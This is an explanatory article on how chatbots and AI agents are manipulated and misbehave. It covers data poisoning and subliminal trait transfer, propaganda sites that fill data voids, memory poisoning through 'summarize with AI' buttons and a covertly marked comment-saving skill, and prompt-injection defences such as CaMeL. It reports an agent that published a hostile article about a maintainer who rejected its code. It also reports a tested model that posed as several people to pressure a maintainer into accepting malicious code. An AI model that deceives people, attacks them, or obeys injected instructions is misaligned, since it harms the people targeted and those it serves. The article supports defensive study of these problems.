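A content filter checks whether a document contains something harmful, but no single list of numbers mentions owls, and a teacher without the trait could have written the same list. The difference is in how often certain numbers appear across thousands of lists, which a filter that checks them one at a time can't measure. The calculation also indicates that filtering can fail. Leaving out some prompts removes rows from *J*, but |*Jd*|² remains positive unless the teacher's change has no effect on any of the remaining outputs.

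A developer could find such a difference by comparing the text with answers from the same model without the trait, given the same prompts. That requires knowing which model wrote the text. A useful record of origin would name the model, its exact version and its base model, and include the instructions and prompts. A developer could then avoid fine-tuning a model on text from models that share its base model. If a teacher model later turned out to be misaligned, the developer could also find every dataset containing its text. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) warns that without a way to trace such a failure, it may be impossible to find the model that caused it.

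Records of which model wrote a text would not solve the whole problem. A publisher can lie, or name the model truthfully but leave out that it was instructed to love owls. Choosing text from a model unrelated to the one being trained would be a good precaution against traits passed on through number sequences, but not against poisoned prose, whose effects passed between different companies' models.

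Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend testing the trained model as well as checking its data. When they directly questioned models that had a pro-Reagan bias but no backdoor, a second model judged that something was wrong in every test, compared with 30% of tests on an unpoisoned model. Direct questions worked much less well on models with a backdoor.

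## Mass-produced pages that steer chatbot answers

A search assistant may also repeat a false statement it retrieves from a web page, even if the page contains no hidden instructions and has not entered a training corpus. In early 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested this with an article on his personal website. It ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put him first, citing a made-up contest in South Dakota. According to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, Google and ChatGPT were presenting the ranking as fact within 24 hours.

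### Questions with few good sources

Germain's article had almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show practically no searches on the subject. Researchers call a query like this, with few good sources, a data void. The term comes from work on search engines, but it applies equally to chatbots that rely on them.

Suppose a chatbot reads the five highest-ranked pages for each question, and a competitor of the kettle shop publishes three pages claiming that the shop's K17 model releases nickel into the water. If someone asks whether electric kettles are safe, the search engine might find those three pages and, say, 300 others. Even if it picked five at random, the average number of the competitor's pages among them would be only 5 × 3/303 ≈ 0.05.

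If someone asks whether the K17 releases nickel, the only other relevant page may be the shop's own, which doesn't mention nickel. The chatbot then reads four pages, of which three say the K17 releases nickel and none denies it, because nobody had a reason to deny the claim before it was made. Anyone who invents a specific lie has this advantage until somebody notices and publishes a correction.

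Bad answers of this kind can also occur without an attacker. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza to stop the cheese sliding off. Germain attributes such mistakes to the summaries picking up wrong material from across the internet.

### The Pravda network

The largest known attempt to fill the web with such pages is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that started in April 2022. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries and named after a city, a region or a subject such as NATO.

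The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or roughly 3.6 million a year. Pulse Z reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. The institute's 2024 figure is well below the American Sunlight Project's estimate of about 10,000 a day, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

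Most of this work appears to be automatic. The sites copy articles from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and translate them into dozens of languages. It isn't clear what software translates them, so the articles may not be AI-written in the strict sense.

Very few people read these pages. The English-language site Pravda-en.com averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for RT.com, the Russian state broadcaster's site. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, adds that the sites have no search function, scroll badly and contain obvious mistranslations.

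The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably meant to target AI models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". NewsGuard treats this purpose as confirmed, but the evidence is circumstantial. The operators use search-engine optimisation, which would help their pages reach people as well as chatbots. Sites that nobody reads could also exist to impress whoever pays for them, since a contractor can report millions of articles as an achievement.

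DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes links to the network's articles in Wikipedia's references and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. A Wikipedia citation makes a false claim look much more credible to a reader, and probably to a chatbot.

### Two audits of the same claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 5% for four chatbots.

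| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15 false claims, each worded three ways | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 from ten chatbots | 416 from four chatbots, each tested in eight sessions |
| What counted as a false answer | Repeating the claim, even with a warning to be cautious | Confirming the claim |
| False answers | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers linking to the network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

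The two audits differ much less in the last row than in the row above it. Pages from the network appeared in both at fairly similar rates, so most of the dispute is about what the chatbots did with the claims.

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the two audits. Only one of NewsGuard's three versions of each question was neutral. Another assumed the claim was true, for example by asking why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's network Truth Social (he hadn't). The third imitated someone trying to produce disinformation. If 5% of the answers to the neutral versions were false, as in the other audit, about 48% of the remaining 300 answers would have to be false to reach NewsGuard's total. That is plausible, but the published totals don't separate answers by wording.

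Wording can't explain everything, though. NewsGuard also asked a neutral question, whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and four of the ten chatbots said they had. Alyukov and colleagues reused this question and four others from NewsGuard's report, but they ran their test on 22 April, almost seven weeks after the report came out. By then, the report and news coverage of it were available as corrections. In their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, the neutral question about Truth Social produced no links to the network.

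The results also depend on how answers are scored. Some answers in the second audit presented the network's claims as one side of "conflicting reports". NewsGuard might have counted these as false, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Their stricter definition is better for measuring how often chatbots assert a lie, but it leaves out answers that mislead readers by saying that reports conflict about an invented event.

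NewsGuard's headline figure also doesn't measure the network's influence. At least 95 of the 151 false answers it counted contained no link to the network. Some of these answers lacked links because two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. But the network copies its stories from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have found them in the original source.

### Flooding or scarcity

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain their results better than deliberate manipulation. They compared three kinds of question:

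| Kind of question | Answers | Answers linking to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the press had widely covered | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found only in the network's own stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

A chatbot could find plenty of reliable reporting on whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, but if asked whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, it might find little except the claim itself. The team reasons that successful manipulation would have produced links in answers to all kinds of questions.

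The pattern supports the role of data voids, but this explanation is compatible with flooding. The team doubt that the network targets data voids, because it republishes everything, including stories that mainstream outlets cover. But a network that republishes everything can fill data voids without targeting them. Questions about obscure claims are vulnerable because few other sources cover them, and the network has probably already published a pro-Kremlin article that a chatbot can use to answer.

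Data voids also explain the links better than the false answers. Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links, and xAI's Grok-2 the other six. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to the network. It may have taken the claims from other sites or from its training data, or guessed. Alyukov and colleagues consider guessing unlikely because several chatbots sometimes gave the same wrong answer, but this is weak evidence when the only possible answers are yes and no.

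Both audits are small. The 416 answers came from only 13 questions, and most chatbots gave nearly the same answers from one session to the next. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so neither percentage is a good guide to today's chatbots. The team still seems right that people who ask about widely reported subjects will rarely get an answer based on the network's pages, and that the risk is concentrated in questions few people ask.

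An obscure question attracts so few readers that writing a page for it by hand would seldom be worthwhile, but a model can write pages for thousands of such questions. At $15 per million output tokens, 10,000 pages of 800 tokens each would cost about $120. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's audit, reports that the company had counted more than 3,000 AI-generated news and information sites by March 2026. Most of these sites presumably exist to earn advertising money, but they could fill data voids just as well.

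### Companies that rank themselves first

Germain got the idea from a search-optimisation expert, who told him that businesses were already doing this on a large scale. He described a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, cited a company's own blog post in about 44% of cases. These posts ranked the company first, above ten competitors. He also found a chatbot repeating claims about a medical product from a fake study that the product's maker had put online.

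Self-serving rankings aren't necessarily false, and search engines have always had to deal with them. But a search result shows whose site a ranking comes from, and a reader who sees that a man has named himself hot-dog champion on his own website will probably be sceptical. A chatbot may also link to the site, but Germain says that people now click on links much less often.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

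A planted page affects an answer only when the chatbot retrieves it. Many assistants now also save facts and preferences about their users, such as a preferred writing style, and apply them in later conversations. Putting false or biased information into this memory is called memory poisoning. It is more valuable to an attacker than a planted page because it can affect later answers without the chatbot retrieving the page again.

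Microsoft (2026) reported in February that 31 companies were trying to steer chatbot answers through buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. A web address can contain a ready-made prompt, and most major assistants put that prompt in the input box when someone follows the link. The buttons' prompts requested a summary but also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some also contained whole paragraphs of advertising. The companies were real businesses in fields including health and finance, and one was a security vendor. Free tools, including a package called CiteMET, generate the buttons.

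Unlike Germain's article, this method uses an instruction. Microsoft lists separating a user's requests from outside content as one of its defences, but a prompt from a button appears in the user's own input box, so the software could easily treat it as the user's request.

Microsoft found the 50 prompts by examining links in email traffic over 60 days. The total is probably too low, because it leaves out buttons whose links nobody emailed. It also doesn't measure how many people clicked or how often an assistant saved the instruction. Microsoft says only that success varied between assistants and over time.

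Even a mild instruction to trust a site could have wider effects than the company intended. Many of these sites have comment sections, and Microsoft warns that an assistant might also trust what strangers write there.

### Comments that reach an agent's memory

In *MEMORY Wins All*, a paper for the 2027 ACM Web Conference, Seo, Choi and colleagues tested whether social media comments that contain no instructions could bias an agent's memory. The attacker publishes a skill that summarises social media feeds and posts comments that steer an ordinary discussion towards an opinion, such as a preference for one brand of car. The user has to install the skill for the attack to work.

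The skill has to recognise the attacker's comments among all the others. To make this possible, the attacker replaces some words with synonyms according to a secret key. The key turns each of *m* chosen word positions into a 0 or a 1. Ordinary text gives about half ones, and the attacker picks synonyms that give more. If *p* is the share of ones, the skill calculates

*z* = (*p* − ½) / √(1/(4*m*))

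and saves the comment to memory if *z* is above about 1.64. For example, a comment with 27 ones in 40 positions has *p* = 0.675 and *z* ≈ 2.2, so the skill saves it. About 5% of ordinary comments would also pass by chance. The skill adds a note to each saved comment about which future decisions it might help with, so that the agent will consult it later.

The team ran the attack on a private copy of Moltbook, with 7,000 planted comments and an OpenClaw agent. When asked for recommendations or opinions, six smaller models gave the answer the attacker wanted 97.9% of the time, compared with 17.9% when the memory was clean. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 41.8% to 91.0%. The team attributes these results to four tasks in the paper's abstract, but the results cover only two. In a third task, summarising emails, the attack succeeded less often against GPT-5.5, with a rate as low as 33% for celebrity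 rumours.

Testing the attack with parts removed shows which parts make it effective. The figures are the percentages of answers from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that matched the attacker's opinion.

| Set-up | Brands | Celebrity rumours | Politics | Public figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 27 | 45 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Comments, but no marking or added note | 22 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Marked comments saved without the note | 83 | 14 | 85 | 84.5 |
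| Full attack | 100 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

In three of the four categories, the comments alone did worse than no attack. Other people's comments drowned them out, so someone who can only post on social media would have gained almost nothing. The danger comes from the skill, which contains no malicious code and no opinion of its own. It passed eight security scanners and the checks of ClawHub, OpenClaw's official skill store.

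Seo and colleagues also tested ordinary Reddit discussions, with no planted comments. Saving a summary of the whole discussion raised the share of biased answers from 45% to 55%, a difference of 12 answers in 120, which may be due to chance. Saving only the comments on one side raised it to 73%. An agent's choice of what to save can therefore bias its answers even when every comment is genuine.

The attack worked less well when the model already had accurate knowledge of the subject. The team planted support for 200 conspiracy theories about historical events, and GPT-5.5 agreed in 28% of cases. When they replaced the famous names with invented ones, it agreed in 63%. A model's own knowledge seems to protect it much as good sources protect a search assistant. Unfamiliar names leave a gap in that knowledge, similar to a data void in search.

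As a defence, the team had a language model check every new memory entry for bias. It caught 82.1% of the planted entries and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. A false alarm does little harm here, since the agent only loses a comment from its memory. However, the filter caught just 63% of the political entries, and the team didn't test it against comments rewritten to get past it.

### Corrections and other remedies

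Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. After his BBC story appeared, Scientific American interviewed him, and the presenter searched for the best hula-hooping traffic police officers. Google's summary named officers Germain had invented for a second planted page.

Microsoft reports that it could no longer reproduce some of the memory attacks on Copilot, but it gives no success rates from before or after its changes. It advises users to check their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, which is sensible, although few people are likely to do it regularly.

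Blocking known propaganda sites would have limited effect. NewsGuard notes that the Pravda network keeps adding domains and that its stories remain available from the sources it copies. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through so many fringe sites that chatbots pick it up without depending on any one source.

Alyukov and colleagues would rather fill the data voids. They suggest that search engines warn both users and chatbots when a query has few reliable results, and work with news organisations to publish accurate information on neglected subjects. Google already shows such warnings on some searches, but inconsistently. There is a little evidence that corrections help. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney published an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected the claims about Truth Social and the burned effigy and linked to fact-checkers (UTS,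 2025). But those two claims had received a lot of publicity by then, and most false claims about everyday products, such as kettles, will never receive as much.

A correction can even strengthen a false claim. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival article naming herself the hot-dog champion, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

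## AI-written posts aimed at human readers

Germain planted a false article about himself as a test. In February 2026, an AI agent published a hostile article about a volunteer who had rejected its code.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. An AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw and had its own GitHub account and blog. According to Willison (2026), it proposed a small speed improvement in response to an issue labelled as suitable for beginners. Shambaugh closed the pull request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice.

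Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human to be involved in every code contribution. He had also spent longer writing up this issue than fixing it would have taken, so that a new programmer could learn by fixing it. The maintainers later decided that the change wasn't worth making.

By an informal count, about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's post rather than to his own account. Some of those commenters may already have believed that a project should judge code regardless of who wrote it.

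The agent's owner came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the project a social experiment, in which the agent would fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The owner claimed to have sent the agent mostly very short messages, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. In one sentence of the statement, taken literally, the owner admits to telling the agent what to say, but the owner probably left out a "not".

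The owner also published the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a programming god and included instructions to have strong opinions and not back down. It contained no instructions to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the owner didn't know when some of the lines were added.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without being told to, 20% that the owner ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. The account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the post appeared eight hours in, which is strong evidence against a person typing everything. It is only weak evidence about whether the owner ordered the attack, because an agent that otherwise runs by itself needs only one message. The agent later apologized and attacked nobody else, which fits somewhat better with it having acted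 without instructions. But nobody has verified the owner's statement or seen the messages to the agent.

Shambaugh argues that whether the owner intended the attack matters less than people think, because such attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That is true for the victim, but intent matters for prevention. An inattentive owner could have stopped this post by having the agent ask before publishing, while a malicious owner would have approved it.

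### False quotes and later searches

On 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that attributed made-up quotations to Shambaugh. Two days later, its *Editor's Note* (2026) confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations, and the site retracted the article. Futurism reported that Ars Technica also dismissed the reporter.

Shambaugh first guessed that a chatbot had invented the quotes because it couldn't read his blog, which blocks AI crawlers. But according to the reporter's explanation, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, he had asked an experimental tool to extract exact quotations from the post, and it refused because the post described harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. If the false quotes came from that session, ChatGPT produced them even though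 the pasted text contained the real ones.

Shambaugh sees the retraction as a sign that accountability still works for a news site, which has named editors and readers who can complain. Nobody had to answer for the agent's post in the same way.

He also worried about software that might later search for his name. In a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), he wrote that a person who found the post would probably be confused but could ask him about it or look at the discussion on GitHub, while another agent might do neither.

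Suppose an employer uses a search assistant to research job applicants. Most people have few web pages about them, so one hostile article could make up much of what the assistant retrieves. This shortage of pages is a data void, like the one Germain used. A news story with invented quotes would make things worse, because the assistant could treat it as a second, more reputable source. Shambaugh is now fairly well protected because many people have written about the case, and he had the time and knowledge to publish his own account within a day. A victim whose story nobody reports would have neither advantage.

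When Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research the case, safety filters often ended the conversation. He thought the AI companies were regulating themselves. Two commenters on his blog instead suggested that people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a test phrase that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. If they are right, text posted by strangers blocked a chatbot's answers about him, though it did not change their content.

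### False identities in a security test

MJ Rathbun's profile and blog made it fairly obvious that it was an AI agent, but in July 2026 an agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) posed as several people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test, in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge and could use the open internet. The agent that posed as people, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used these identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

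False identities can work because people give weight to independent opinions. Suppose a maintainer thinks a change is as likely to be good as bad, and that each favourable comment is twice as likely if the change is good. Four independent favourable comments would then raise the odds from even to 2⁴ = 16 to 1. If whoever proposed the change wrote all four, the odds should stay even.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the 21% figure doesn't measure how often the model tried to deceive people.

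The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. Mistakes in some of the task descriptions made the challenge look impossible to complete within the rules. AISI can't say with certainty when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The 21% is therefore a poor guide to how products on sale behave, but the case shows that a model can deceive people in this way without being told to.

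### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers from the University of Zurich used the forum to test how persuasive AI-written comments were. According to The Decoder, they posted 1,783 of these comments over four months without telling the forum's members or moderators.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm and had kept the use of AI secret because disclosing it would have made the study unfeasible. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments.

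The false identities make this worse than undisclosed AI use alone. Readers can check an argument, but they have to take a stranger's word when the stranger claims to be a rape survivor, and in this case the claim was false.

A university ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but called the risks minimal and said suppressing the results would be disproportionate. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the ethics committee had recommended changes to the experiment, but that its decisions were not legally binding. The researchers eventually decided not to publish.

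A preliminary write-up circulated, but no reviewed study was published, so the results are not good evidence of how persuasive the comments were. Even published results would have been hard to generalise, because members of this forum ask to hear opposing arguments.

The importance of the question didn't justify the method, since researchers could have studied it without deceiving a community. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum, with no unwitting participants. A later study also tested live conversations with people who had agreed to take part.

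### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far that AI can out-persuade skilled people. The study included four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at AISI, which funded the study.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each of them to a text chat with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that discussed something unrelated. The persuasive chats typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants had consented to the research but didn't know whether their partner was human. After the chat, they rated the proposal again. The table shows how much further each group of persuaders moved opinions than the unrelated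 chat did.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Choice of topics, about 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters | A further 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 |
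| AI models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI.

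The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the team made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Across the groups, persuasiveness rose with the number of claims and was less closely related to the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied. However, the limit changed length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

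The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6. The gap of 14.7 pence is clear. The paper also describes the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be as low as 1.5 pence or as high as 11.6.

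Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Why a post is not a conversation

These results don't show that an AI-written post would persuade better than one written by a person. The experiment stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. These limits were necessary to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they made speed very important. Someone writing an article can spend a week on it and include 37 claims or more. If the AI was more persuasive because it could produce more information in a few minutes, much of its advantage should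 disappear when both sides have time to prepare.

People also have to come across a post and choose to read it. The participants were paid and spent 15 minutes on one subject, whereas most people who see a post can ignore it or stop after a sentence. A post also can't be tailored to a particular reader's objections as they arise, and someone else may reply with a correction.

A weakly persuasive post can still have a large total effect if enough people read it. A post that shifts each reader's opinion by half a point would need 26,000 readers to match the total effect of a thousand conversations that each shift an opinion by 13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness because exposure varies much more. This suggests that the risk from published AI text depends more on how many posts a model can write and where they appear than on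 how convincing each one is.

### The cost of reading

A post can also do harm without persuading anyone, because somebody has to spend time reading it. This is a particular problem for reports of security flaws, which maintainers can't safely ignore. If checking a report takes *t* hours on average and a fraction *g* of the reports are real, then

hours spent per real flaw = *t* / *g*

If a project spends half an hour checking each report and one report in four is real, it spends two hours per real flaw. If AI-written reports lower that share to one in twenty, it spends ten hours per real flaw, even though the number of real flaws is unchanged. A fluent, detailed false report can take longer to check than an obvious mistake, so the time per report may also rise.

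Maintainers can let an AI agent read the reports, but that creates the weakness attackers used against Cline. Matplotlib's rule that a person must be involved in each contribution is safer. The rule is hard to enforce, since an agent can claim that a person is supervising it, but it gives maintainers a reason to close a request without a long review.

Personal attacks also take less effort to publish than to answer. Shambaugh spent hours on his first reply to a post that had taken the agent's owner almost no effort. He warns that one person with a hundred agents could target thousands of people. Machine authorship matters most at that scale, because few people would write thousands of such articles, although anyone could have written the one about him.

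### Finding the people behind the accounts

Showing that a machine wrote a post is often easier than finding out who is responsible for it. Shambaugh had identified MJ Rathbun as an AI agent before it attacked him. He could later tell its posts from its owner's by their spelling and the shape of their apostrophes, and GitHub's records showed when the agent had been active, but none of this revealed the owner's name.

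An AI may be able to pass as human without losing much of its persuasive effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, participants rated the AI as 7.5 points more human-like when it wrote short, slow messages. Its persuasive effect fell by about 4 points but still matched that of the coached debaters. The team also cites reports that covert influence operations already use AI to converse with the public.

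Accounts that work together can reveal themselves by posting at the same time or in the same words, as some did on Moltbook. A model can easily vary the wording, so timing and technical records are probably more dependable. AISI discovered its agent's false identities only after its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test computer. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. Ordinary maintainers can't see such records, so when several accounts agree with one another, the safest response is to ignore their agreement and judge the code.

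## How developers protect models and agents from injected instructions

A language model has no dependable way to ignore part of the text it receives, so developers use four kinds of defence against injected instructions. They train the model to give some sources less authority than others, mark untrusted text so that it stands out, screen text with a separate detector, and limit what an agent can do after reading it. The first three make an attack less likely to fool the model, and limits on the agent can still protect the user if one does.

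Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. Someone else with access to the notes has added an instruction to also send the document to a second address. The assistant has to read the notes to do the task, so it will see the instruction.

### Ranking, marking and detecting

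In a typical ranking of instructions, the developer's standing instructions come first, the user's request comes second, and text from a file, web page or tool has no authority. A developer can train a model to respect this order with tasks like the one about Bob. Software plants an instruction in the notes, lets the model attempt the task and scores the result. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe this scoring rule:

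score = *U* × (1 − *A*)

Here *U* is 1 if the model completes the user's task, and *A* is 1 if it carries out the injected one. The model scores 1 if it emails only Bob, and 0 if it also emails the attacker or treats the document as suspicious and stops. Stopping has to count as a failure because the user's request was harmless and the document still needs to be sent. But both mistakes get the same score, so the score gives the model little information about what it did wrong.

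Spotlighting doesn't require training the model. Before the model sees untrusted text, the assistant's software marks it, for example by putting a special character between the words or by encoding the whole text. The standing instructions tell the model not to obey anything marked this way. A related method repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, point out that such methods are easy to add to existing software but still rely on what the model has learned, so they can't guarantee protection.

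A detector is a separate, usually small model that reads the notes first and estimates whether they contain an injection. Blocking the whole file stops the attack, but the user's task also fails. Some filters instead try to remove only the injected instruction and pass on the rest.

When attacks are rare, detectors can also raise far more false alarms than correct ones. The search of Common Crawl described earlier found injections on about 8 pages per million. A detector that wrongly flagged one clean page in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms for those 8 pages, and users would soon learn to ignore its warnings. An attacker can also keep rewording an instruction until it gets through, which is almost free with a language model. Willison therefore considers a detector that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security.

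Companies often use several of these defences together. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines spotlighting with a detector called Prompt Shields and has developed FIDES, a system that controls where data can go.

### CaMeL and Bob's document

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model plans the work and chooses the tools. It never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended this idea in 2025 with CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). The example of Bob's document comes from their paper, and Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the system handles such requests.

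The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and attaches labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the two main labels, which record where the value came from and who may read it.

| Step in the program | Who does it | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
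| Find the meeting notes | Interpreter, using a search tool | The text comes from notes that others can edit |
| Extract the document's name and Bob's address | Quarantined model | Both values come from the notes |
| Fetch the document | Interpreter, using a file tool | The document is private, with a list of permitted readers |
| Check the policy for sending email | Interpreter | The address is untrusted, and the document has restricted readers |
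| Send the email | Interpreter, if the policy allows it | |

The instruction to send a second email has no effect because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the notes, and the program sends only one email. The quarantined model may well be fooled, but it can only return a name and an address.

A cleverer attacker would replace Bob's address in the notes with his own. Splitting the assistant into two models doesn't prevent this, because the program still sends the planned email, but to the wrong person. CaMeL is meant to catch this with labels that record that the address came from the notes. A policy can then allow the email only if the recipient is already a trusted contact or a permitted reader of the document. Otherwise the interpreter blocks the email or prompts the user.

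If Bob has a new address, the policy will stop that email too. The user then has to recognise the address, and people who see many approval requests tend to approve them without looking. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the work of writing and maintaining the policies.

### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks with simulated tools, such as a bank account or an inbox, while facing pre-written injections meant to divert them. The table combines two reruns, one from *SecureClaw* (2026) and one from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). The banking figures add up the results for two models and leave out attack runs that didn't finish.

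| Test | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, whole benchmark | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, policies off | 5 of 622 | 66 of 96 (69%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, policies on | 0 of 588 | 36 of 96 (38%) |

Both teams were promoting their own systems, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to its test, so the completion rates may be somewhat too low. The two teams still agree that CaMeL blocks these attacks but fails at many ordinary tasks.

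In the banking tests, the policies stopped the last 5 of 622 attacks but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. The fixed plan alone stops most attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, such as a payment when the user had asked for a summary of transactions.

But this comparison understates the value of the policies, because AgentDojo's attacks were written in advance and not designed to beat CaMeL. An attacker who knew how the system worked would change the data instead of the plan, as with Bob's address.

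CaMeL is also expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on a typical AgentDojo task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the method to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model had to write long programs covering many situations the agent might meet, and it accounted for most of the cost.

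### What CaMeL doesn't stop

Some tasks require an agent to act on the contents of an untrusted file. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill described in a text file, an attacker can replace the bill with a false one. The agent then makes the one payment the user requested, but the money goes to the attacker. A policy could forbid payments based on files, but then the agent couldn't pay genuine bills either.

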